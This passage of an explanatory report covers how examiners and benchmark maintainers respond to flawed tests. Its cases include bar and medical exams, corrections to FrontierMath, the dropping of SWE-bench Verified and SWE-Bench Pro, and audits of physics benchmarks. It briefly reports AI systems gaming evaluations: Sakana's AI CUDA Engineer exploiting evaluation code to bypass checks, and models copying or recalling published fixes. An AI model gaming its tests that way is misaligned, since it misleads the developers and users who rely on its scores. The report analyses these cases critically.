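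If the 2025 candidates were as able as their predecessors, about 36% would have passed a normal exam, 29 percentage points below the final rate. On that assumption, at least 1,200 people passed who would normally have failed, and the number is larger if some people like candidate C remained among the failures. The mix of candidates gives no reason to think they were unusually able. Graduates of law schools approved by the American Bar Association, who usually do much better than graduates of other schools, made up 39% of those taking the full exam, compared with an average of 51% over the previous ten years.

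These extra passes are false passes by California's usual standard, but the people who received them may still be competent. The standard is partly a policy choice, and the Supreme Court had already lowered it from 1440 to 1390 in 2020. The State Bar maintained that 534 was still a sound measure of minimum competence, but it had reached that number by making allowances for a bad exam, and no panel had judged that a minimally competent lawyer would score so low.

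Candidates with approved accommodations, such as extra time for a disability, were among those who might have suffered most, but 65.1% of them passed in the initial results, compared with an average of 31% over the previous decade. Some had complained that they never received their accommodations. The high pass rate does not help anyone who failed without the extra time they were due, and HumRRO's review was also to examine those complaints.

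### The audit, the lawsuits and the next exam

The Auditor reported in July 2026 that the exam had cost $5.1 million, not counting continuing litigation, and that refunds and fee waivers had reduced revenue by at least another $4 million. From 2022 to 2024, the State Bar had spent an average of $7.7 million a year on two exams. The State Bar agreed with the Auditor's recommendations to improve planning, question review, oversight of contractors and software testing, but none of these would change the result of anyone who took the exam.

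The State Bar sued Meazure Learning in May 2025, alleging that the company misrepresented how many people it could test remotely. The case was still open in June 2026, but Law360's *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action* reports that the State Bar has since settled and that candidates reached their own agreement with the company a month later. The candidates' lawyers have asked a federal court for preliminary approval of the $1.35 million agreement, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*. Divided equally among 4,231 people, that would be about $320 each before legal costs. The company also agreed to complete quality checks before it supervises future bar exams.

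The Supreme Court ordered the State Bar to hold the July 2025 exam in person and to use the NCBE's multiple-choice questions again. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces July 2025 Bar Exam Results* (2025) reported a pass rate of 54.8%, close to the 53.8% in July 2024.

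## Testing again

California's bar examiners adjusted the scores of thousands of people, but only 78 took any part of the March retake. Adjusting scores works only if the answers still show what a candidate knows; otherwise, a sound result requires a new test.

### When the old answers are beyond repair

Suppose a candidate would get 70% of an exam's questions right in the long run. With 100 answers, chance typically moves the observed percentage by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. If a server failure destroys all but 20 of the answers, the typical error grows to 10.2 points, and the result can't show whether the candidate deserves to pass when the pass mark is 65%. Imputation can't fix this, because it would estimate the other 80 answers from the same 20.

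After a leak, the examiners have every candidate's answers but may not be able to trust them. A candidate who knows half the material and has seen 60 of the 100 questions can score 80, with 60 from those questions and 20 from the rest. An honest candidate who knows 80% of the material gets the same score. If the examiners know which questions leaked, they can rescore everyone on the other 40, although a shorter test is less reliable. If the whole paper leaked, they cannot tell honest scores from inflated ones unless they find out who saw it.

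A test can measure the wrong thing even when the answers are complete, honest and correctly marked. Another version built to the same plan would have the same gap, so the examiners need to write new questions on the missing topic and give them to everyone who took the exam.

### Who sits again and which result counts

A retest can cover everyone or only the affected candidates, and it can be compulsory or optional. The examiners also have to decide whether the new result replaces the old one or candidates keep the better of the two. If they keep the better result, a candidate with a chance p of passing one sitting has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)² of passing at least one of two, assuming that p stays the same and the two results are independent.

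| Rule | Weak candidate | Strong candidate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One sitting, or new result replaces old | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Better of two results counts | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Candidate must pass both times | 0.09 | 0.64 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates who don't deserve to pass and 100 who do, one sitting produces about 30 false passes and 20 false fails. With a second sitting, counting the better result gives 51 false passes and 4 false fails, while requiring two passes gives 9 and 36. The choice of rule therefore has much the same effect as moving the passing score.

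Counting the better result is less generous if the first sitting was badly disrupted. Suppose noise cut the weak candidate's chance of passing the first sitting to 0.1 and the strong candidate's to 0.4. Their chances over both sittings are then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88, which are still higher than their chances of 0.3 and 0.8 at one quiet sitting.

Examiners sometimes try to avoid this advantage by making the retest optional and letting the new result replace the old. If candidates on a pass/fail exam already know their results, their chances are the same as when the better result counts, because those who passed don't retake the exam and those who failed can't do worse. In a competition for limited places, candidates with a middling rank do risk a worse result by sitting again.

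Testing only the affected candidates spares everyone else a retest, but the examiners need a reliable list of who was affected. They also have to equate the scores from the two papers so that they can be compared. If places are limited, giving one candidate a second chance can deprive another of a place. This is a good reason to let the new result replace the old one in a competition, though a licensing board might reasonably count the better of the two.

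### Why scores change between sittings

Very low scores tend to include some bad luck and very high scores some good luck, and luck rarely repeats itself. On a second test, extreme scorers therefore tend to move toward the average, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. If the two versions are equally hard and nobody's ability has changed, the prediction is

expected second score = group average + reliability × (first score − group average)

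On a test with an average score of 65 and a reliability of 0.84, a candidate who first scored 50 can expect to score 52.4 on a retest, and one who first scored 85 can expect 81.8. If examiners retest only the people who failed, the group's average will therefore rise even if nothing went wrong at the first sitting, so the rise does not prove that a disruption had lowered their scores.

The same effect complicates a retest of people suspected of cheating. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, second scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 × √(1 − 0.84²), or 5.4 points. An honest candidate who scored 85 would score 75 or lower about one time in ten, so a modest fall is weak evidence of cheating.

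Candidates also change between sittings, unlike an AI model that evaluators can rerun unaltered. They may have kept studying or stopped, depending on whether they expected to pass. A few extra weeks help candidates who can afford tutoring more than those who have to work, and others fall ill or can't travel again. Current competence is arguably what matters for a licence, but in a competition the extra weeks give retested candidates an opportunity their rivals did not have.

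### India's 2024 medical entrance exam

India selects medical students through the National Eligibility cum Entrance Test (NEET-UG), which the National Testing Agency (NTA) runs. In the Supreme Court judgment *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, D. Y. Chandrachud (2024), then India's chief justice, wrote that more than 2.3 million people sat the exam on 5 May 2024 for about 108,000 places on the main medical degree. They had 200 minutes to answer 180 questions. They gained four marks for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and the maximum score was 720.

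At some centres, 1,563 candidates did not get the full 200 minutes. The NTA gave them compensatory marks using a "normalisation formula" (Supreme Court of India, 2024). Any such estimate was bound to be contentious. A candidate who lost 20 minutes lost enough time to answer 18 questions, worth up to 72 marks. Only 45 marks separated rank 56,000 (622 marks), roughly the number of places in government colleges, from rank 108,000 (577 marks).

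Other candidates objected when the results came out on 4 June. A second NTA committee met from 10 to 12 June and recommended withdrawing the compensatory marks. Each of the 1,563 candidates could then take a new test, which alone would determine their rank, or keep their original score without those marks. The Supreme Court found this "fair, reasonable and justified", and the retest took place on 23 June. After the NTA removed the marks and held the retest, the number of perfect scores in the whole exam fell from 67 to 61.

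The arrangement replaced an estimate with new evidence, and candidates who sat again could not keep the better of their two scores. It still favoured some candidates over others. Someone whose uncompensated score was 500 had little hope of a place and could risk a retest. Someone with 640 would probably keep that score, even though the lost time had lowered it. Those who sat again also had seven more weeks to prepare.

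The retest paper had to be about as hard as the original because the retested candidates were competing with more than two million others. Between ranks 56,000 and 108,000, one mark moved a candidate about 1,150 places on average. Getting one more question right instead of wrong added five marks, or nearly 5,800 places. The same issue arose for about 3,307 candidates at eight centres who had completed a reserve paper by mistake. The NTA kept their results, saying that its moderators had made the two papers equally difficult.

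Rescoring was enough to correct another fault in the same exam. The NTA had accepted two answers to a question about atoms because an old edition of a textbook supported the second. The court consulted three physicists, who found that only one answer was correct. It then ordered the NTA to revise everyone's marks. Of the 61 people with perfect scores, 44 had chosen the wrong answer, so only 17 perfect scores remained.

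### Should everyone sit again?

The petitioners also wanted the court to cancel the whole exam because the paper had leaked. According to the NTA, an intruder entered a school strongroom in the city of Hazaribagh on the morning of the exam and photographed the questions. By July, federal investigators had identified about 155 people who appeared to have benefited from the leak, roughly 125 in Hazaribagh and 30 in Patna.

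In a full retest, everyone answers the same new paper under the same conditions, so people who bought the old answers lose their advantage even if nobody ever identifies them. This matters in a competition, because each undetected cheat who wins a place takes it from somebody else. Disqualifying only the cheats who are caught would reward those who were better at hiding.

But a retest would have required nearly 15,000 people to sit the exam again for every beneficiary identified. The court expected it to delay admissions by several months, reduce the future supply of doctors and especially disadvantage students from marginalised communities. Candidates had already paid for travel and preparation, and some could not easily pay again.

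In a retest, many honest candidates would also have lost their places by chance. Suppose chance typically moves a score by 20 marks, the equivalent of four questions. At the average of 1,150 candidates per mark, and ignoring reserved places, about 1,150 × 20 / √π, or 13,000, of the people inside the top 108,000 at one sitting would fall outside it at the next, and another 13,000 would replace them. The second selection would be no less accurate than a fair first one, but it would displace many people who had done nothing wrong. That is justified if fraud has corrupted a large share of the places, but hard to justify for 155 people whom investigators can identify.

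The Supreme Court refused to cancel the exam on 23 July. Its test was whether the breach was systemic, whether it affected the integrity of the whole exam, and whether the authorities could separate the beneficiaries from honest candidates. The evidence had to show a real possibility of systemic malpractice but did not have to prove it conclusively. The court found too little evidence of a widespread leak and concluded that investigators could identify the beneficiaries. It allowed the authorities to act against any others discovered later, even if they had already been admitted.

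Part of the evidence was a comparison of results by city. In Hazaribagh, 126 of 2,733 candidates (4.6%) ranked in the top 108,000, down from 6.0% in 2023. In Patna the share fell from 7.7% to 5.5%. These figures are good evidence against mass cheating in either city, but a small group of cheats could easily go undetected in them. Thirty beneficiaries among Patna's 48,643 candidates could have raised the city's success rate by at most 0.06 percentage points. The Hazaribagh average also does not show how many of the 126 successful candidates were among the roughly 125 suspects. The court's conclusion therefore depended heavily on the investigators' account of how the leak had spread.

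In 2015 the same court had ordered a full retest of an earlier medical entrance exam, although investigators had identified only 44 beneficiaries. A gang had sent answers to candidates during the exam, using at least 300 vests fitted with SIM cards, and investigators traced 358 phone numbers that had transmitted answers. The 44 were probably a small part of the total, and a senior police officer admitted that it might not be possible to find them all. Whether a full retest is necessary depends more on how many cheats remain undetected than on how many have been caught.

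A retest can also be limited to the part of an exam that went wrong. Chandrachud discusses a recruitment process in Uttar Pradesh in which data-entry errors left high scorers out of the interviews. The authorities cancelled everything, but the Supreme Court held that they should have kept the written exam and repeated only the interviews. In another case, the court upheld the cancellation of a school exam at one centre, where about 80% of pupils had passed, compared with an average of 50% elsewhere.

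In 2026 India did hold a full retest. After allegations of another leak, the authorities cancelled the NEET-UG exam of 3 May and gave a new one on 21 June. The retest involved 2.2 million aspiring medical students, according to Gulf Times' *Tight security as India holds exam retest after leak scandal* (2026). It took place seven weeks after the original exam, whereas in 2024 the court ruled 11 weeks after the exam. An early decision makes a full retest less disruptive, but it also gives investigators less time to establish whether one is necessary.

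One press report put turnout at the retest at more than 2 million (The New Indian Express, *NEET-UG retest concludes smoothly; students say paper was tougher than cancelled exam*, 2026), and another put it at over 2.2 million (The Pioneer, *NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam Conducted Under Tight Security Across India*, 2026). Sen's *NEET-UG 2026 re-exam* (2026) reports that a students' federation demanded attendance data, which would help to show how many people a compulsory retest excludes. If just 1% of 2.2 million candidates could not return, 22,000 people would lose their chance of a place that year.

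Students told The New Indian Express that the new paper was harder than the cancelled one. When everyone sits the same paper and places depend on rank, a harder paper does not reduce the number of people admitted. A harder paper would have been a more serious problem in 2024, when only a small group sat the exam again.

A new exam can also leak. The Pioneer described biometric identity checks, video surveillance and armed escorts for the exam papers, and officials reported no leak. Sen reported that videos claiming a leak still circulated, and that the NTA and government fact-checkers dismissed them as fake.

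### The invalidated US medical licensing scores

To practise in the United States, doctors must pass the three Steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In 2024 the USMLE programme questioned the passing scores of a group of candidates and required them to prove their competence again by taking a retest. In a statement, it described "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal" and said that such patterns can indicate earlier access to secret exam content.

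The USMLE's January 2024 policy (USMLE, 2024) gave these candidates 15 days to accept a free retest or ask a committee to reconsider. If the committee ruled against them, they could appeal to a second committee or take the retest. Neither committee heard candidates in person, and the second could overturn the first only if its decision was "clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence". Anyone who did not respond lost the score permanently and could not take any Step for three years.

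Failing the retest also led to a three-year suspension, and another failure after that led to a permanent ban. A candidate who passed received the new result, but the transcript would always show the old one as "Score Not Available". The questioned attempt still counted toward the usual limit of four at each Step, so a candidate who first passed on the fourth attempt appears to have had no retest available.

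The USMLE (2024) said in June 2024 that every candidate it flagged had results so irregular that ordinary sittings would produce them less than once in 100 million cases. Screening a million normal results would produce only about 0.01 false alarms on average, so chance is a very poor explanation if the statistical model is right. But the figure is not the probability that a candidate was innocent, because people who attended the same course might have similar results for legitimate reasons, or might have studied leaked questions without knowing where they came from. The January policy accordingly stated that a questioned score did not necessarily imply misconduct.

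A retest suits this uncertainty because it lets the programme check whether a doctor is competent without proving that anyone cheated. It also protects patients from doctors whose scores came from leaked questions. But a competent doctor can fail by chance. A doctor who has to retake all three Steps, with a 90% chance of passing each, has a 73% chance of passing them all (0.9³) and so a 27% risk of suspension. A doctor whose original passes were honest also has to prove the same ability twice, which other candidates don't have to do.

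The wait for a retest added to the burden on candidates. The programme scheduled retests at a limited number of centres on 14 August 2024 for Step 1, 27 September for the clinical part of Step 2, and 12 and 13 December for Step 3. It planned only one more date for each Step in 2025 and one in 2026, so a candidate who missed a date could wait months or longer. Even a Step 3 score that was not in question was unavailable until the candidate had valid passes in Steps 1 and 2.

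In the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*, Puja, an affected doctor, said that training programmes would avoid Nepali applicants rather than take the risk. If so, naming the country harmed people whose scores the USMLE had never questioned, and a retest could not help them.

Two Nepali doctors, Latika Giri and Swechha Shrestha, brought a proposed class action against the National Board of Medical Examiners, alleging discrimination by ethnicity and national origin. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reported that a federal judge dismissed it on 27 January 2025. The judge held that both doctors had waived their claims by signing release forms and that, in any event, they had not stated valid discrimination claims. The judge did not have to decide on either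 ground whether they had earned their original scores honestly.

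## Correcting or withdrawing an AI benchmark

Rerunning an AI model is usually easier than retesting a person. The harder part of correcting a benchmark is dealing with scores that developers have already published and customers have used to choose a model.

### Four remedies

If the answer key or grader is wrong, benchmark maintainers can rescore the outputs they stored from earlier runs. The corrected scores come from the same runs as the published ones, so they directly replace them, even for models that developers have since retired.

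If the task itself was faulty, the old outputs are responses to the wrong question, so the maintainers have to correct the task and run the models again. Published scores stay uncorrected for any model that is no longer available or that nobody pays to rerun.

Maintainers who change many tasks at once may publish a new version beside the old one. A claim such as "35% on version 1" remains accurate, but readers can't compare it with a score on version 2 unless somebody works out how scores on the two versions correspond.

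When the benchmark is withdrawn, readers learn that earlier claims were based on unreliable scores, but not what those scores should have been.

In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected scores on Tier 4, the research-level part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, faults in two problems had affected earlier scores. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch rescored the stored answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch corrected the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of those models solved it.

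Those two models had also solved the problem that had the faulty grader. Each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems was worth 2.1 percentage points, so the corrections could raise both models' scores by up to 4.2 points. The 10% cutoff presumably saved time and money, but it slightly favoured models that were already ahead, because weaker models were never tested on the corrected problem.

Epoch also gave the benchmark a new version number, 1.1.4. It had also changed the version number two months earlier, after allowing models ten times as much text per problem, because testing conditions can affect scores even when the problems stay the same.

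### FrontierMath version 2

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The new version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

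| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected nearly all the flawed problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed seven of the 19 flawed ones in Tier 4. The correct answer to a research-level problem is probably harder to establish.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical. It reported that all scores were higher and that the ranking of models was similar. One would expect this pattern if most of the errors had caused graders to reject correct answers.

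*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives a rough idea of the size of the change. It cites secondary leaderboards that put GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The corrections alone can barely account for this rise. GPT-5.5's old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Even if those 17 included none of the seven problems that Epoch removed or the 12 that it corrected, solving all 12 corrected problems would have raised the score only to 29 of 41, or 71%. Chance or different test settings probably contributed as well.

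Correcting a benchmark score does not correct every conclusion drawn from it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. But 42% of the problems had errors, which could explain why much or all of that 20% seemed out of reach.

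### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its solution. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others that the rest of the software still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each task, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

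OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

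In 49 of those tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue report never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a software change that fixed three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

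OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because it audited only tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of all 500. The 362 unaudited tasks may include more, especially ones whose tests accept a bad fix. If no model could fairly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

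Some models did pass tasks of this kind, apparently because they had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

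To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so the results show that contamination affected all three models but not how many points it added to their scores.

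OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark and asked other developers to stop reporting scores on it. It could instead have corrected the faulty tests and rescored any solutions it had stored. That would have raised the scores of models whose valid solutions the old tests had rejected, but the models would still have memorized the published fixes.

### The replacement also had to go

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which contains longer and more realistic coding tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete original fix. But OpenAI audited the quality of the tasks only after recommending the benchmark.

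OpenAI retracted the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents that could run the software then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249 (34.1%).

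Three of the main faults cause correct work to fail: tests that check for unstated details, instructions that omit requirements, and instructions that point toward the wrong behaviour. In one task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two. The other main fault is a test that covers too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. The engineers reported this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and the researcher reported it in 4.1%.

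The 30% figure for SWE-Bench Pro refers to the whole benchmark, so it isn't comparable with the 59.4% figure for its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. Known faults affect 16.4% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two audits selected tasks differently, so they don't show which benchmark is worse, but they give no reason to think that SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, had fewer broken tasks.

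The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so the top model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum is 14.4 points. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes.

Copying may explain others. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. It had found that some models copied the correct solution from a project's version history instead of working it out.

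When a different benchmark replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in the benchmark's removal, so it is useful that an outside company had dropped it earlier for a different reason.

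OpenAI could withdraw only its own endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, since other researchers created the benchmark and anyone can still report scores on it. OpenAI has not recommended another replacement.

### How much a correction changes the scores

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version, for which experts checked the questions and answers. They approved 668 items unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle whether the other 689 were valid, so the team released those as a separate set, with notes on the expertise needed to resolve them.

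Seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions and 30 to 40 points on the items with a revised question or answer, which implies that those items made up about a quarter of the set. AI models proposed some of the repairs, although experts made the final choice. If an expert accepted a wrong answer that several models shared, those models' scores would rise without justification.

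In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by the models, the physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
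|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

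The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench, removing 13 questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 26.5% to 30.5% at most, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, chiefly from better grading. The original grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, although the two are equal.

On HLE-Physics, by contrast, removing questions could account for the whole rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, and removed 86 of them as flawed. If the model had always failed those 86, removing them alone would have raised its score from 47.3% to 82.3%, more than the 78.7% it reached. The removals may all have been right, but the corrected score covers only the questions left after an audit of one model's failures.

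Ansari and colleagues did not have CritPt's official answers, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question. Even with no points on the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis reported. The choice of questions therefore can't explain the gap, and the researchers attribute most of it to differences in how the two groups evaluated the answers.

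Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, separated the effect of corrections from real progress more cleanly. WorkBench consists of 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Styles and Miller tested the same model, GPT-4, in the same way on the original and corrected versions, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections changed the wording or answer key of 56 tasks and the grading of others, affecting about 14% of tasks. Ten of the original tasks showed line breaks in an email as the characters `\n`, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed.

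GPT-4's published 2024 score was 43%, lowered by the original software's need to pick the model's commands out of ordinary text. With the new software and the corrected tasks, GPT-4 scored 57%. The best model in 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 98% of the corrected tasks. The new software and the corrections therefore account for 14 points of the apparent 55-point improvement since 2024. Contamination may account for part of the remaining 41 points, since the tasks and answers have been public since 2024.

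In their automated audit, Wang and colleagues removed suspect tasks instead of repairing them, and report that this increased average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. For the recomputed leaderboards, their system also read records of what the agents had done, which helped it find faults that appear only when a task runs. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 sampled major findings from SWE-bench Verified. The system may still have flagged some tasks because agents had failed them, though the researchers tested for this and found that it did not explain the extra findings.

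### Why rankings usually change less

Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks is flawed. A model passes a share s of the sound tasks and a share g of the flawed ones, so its score is

score = (1 − f) × s + f × g

If every model fails all the flawed tasks, each score shrinks by the same proportion. With 20% of tasks flawed, models that pass 90% and 80% of the sound tasks score 72% and 64%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is still ahead.

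A weaker model B overtakes a stronger model A only if it does sufficiently better on the flawed tasks:

f × (g of B − g of A) > (1 − f) × (s of A − s of B)

Suppose model A leads model B by five points on a benchmark's sound tasks. If 10% of all tasks are flawed, B has to beat A by more than 45 points on the flawed tasks to score higher overall. If 30% are flawed, a margin of about 12 points is enough.

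This helps to explain why the models Zhai and colleagues tested kept the same order on the full exam, except that one tie was broken. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Before the revision, a model often had to match a wrong answer to score on those items, so the earlier order was a poor guide to ability.

Rankings are less stable when a flaw affects some models more than others. A grader that rejects unusual notation penalises models that use it, and a test that requires an unstated function name favours models that have seen the original code. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of the three models to first, but its final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was one answer out of 348, so the two were effectively tied.

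GPT-5.6-Sol also took first place from Gemini on UGPhysics. On both benchmarks, the physicists had looked for flaws only among the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed. They therefore left in any questions where a wrong answer key lowered only the other models' scores, and this alone could have changed the ranking. The ranking did not change on the other four physics benchmarks.

### Sakana AI's withdrawn speedups

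A faulty evaluation can also lead to a false claim of progress. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. As Clark reported in *Import AI 401* (2025), the company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. According to the company's report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the system improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of only 1.52 times.

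Soon after Sakana published the kernels, outsiders tried them, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a mistake in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given very different results, which should have prompted a closer look. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found exploits in the evaluation code that let it bypass some checks.

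Such systems are prone to this kind of error because they generate many candidate programs and keep the ones that score best. Even if only one candidate in a thousand exploits a fault in the timing or the correctness check, it may appear to be the fastest, and the system will then select it and build on it. The most impressive results therefore most need a separate test. A few false records would hardly affect a median, but they can account for most of the largest gains that a headline reports.

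Sakana apologised, made its evaluation harder to exploit and said it would revise the paper and its results. Because it had kept the kernels, it could measure them again without repeating the search. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* now has the company's statement above the original news story, so its readers see the correction before the claim, but readers of other reports may never see the correction.

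### Who relied on the old scores

Digital Applied notes that engineering teams use benchmark scores to choose models and justify budgets, and OpenAI says the scores inform its release and safety decisions. Benchmark maintainers have no list of everyone who uses their scores. Cambridge English could email every IELTS candidate whose result had changed, but Epoch and OpenAI had to publish notices and rely on the people affected to read them.

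Epoch's notices were more useful because the first, in May, came a month before the corrected scores. Anyone who read it could put off decisions that depended on FrontierMath. Epoch also kept the old results online, on a page marked "v1, old", so readers can still check what an earlier claim was based on.

OpenAI likewise explained its decisions publicly and explicitly retracted its advice. But by then, a developer who switched to SWE-Bench Pro in February had relied on it for more than four months. Old launch announcements also keep their original scores unless the developer edits them.

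Corrections by outsiders can also leave a benchmark with several versions. Researchers at Alibaba produced HLE-Verified, while Ansari and colleagues made their own selection of HLE's physics questions. A score on "corrected HLE" therefore means little unless the developer names the version. Developers could also choose the version on which their own model looks best.

There seems to be no widely accepted rule on when to correct or retire a benchmark, who should decide, or whom to notify. Zhai and colleagues point out that researchers have paid less attention to checking and revising benchmarks after release than to building them. Wang and colleagues cite guidance including BetterBench, a set of 46 criteria for constructing a benchmark, and a checklist for agent benchmarks that covers tasks, grading and the reporting of results.

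The share of flawed tasks has not determined whether a benchmark is repaired or withdrawn. Epoch repaired FrontierMath, which had errors in 42% of its problems, while OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which had known faults in 16% of its tasks. Epoch could correct most of its problems and had kept nearly all of them private. SWE-bench's original fixes were already public, and models had learned some of them, so better tests would not have been enough to repair the benchmark.

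## Repeating safety evaluations of AI models after a release decision

A wrong score on SWE-bench or FrontierMath mainly misleads people comparing models. Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and which protections it needs. If one of those tests turns out faulty, the model may already have millions of users, and the developer has to find out whether a sound test would have led to a different decision.

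### How evaluations lead to a decision

Several large developers have policies that link a model's abilities to safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs ability thresholds with responses such as access controls, stronger security or a published account of how the company monitors its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar thresholds, called High and Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and could block even internal use before any public release.

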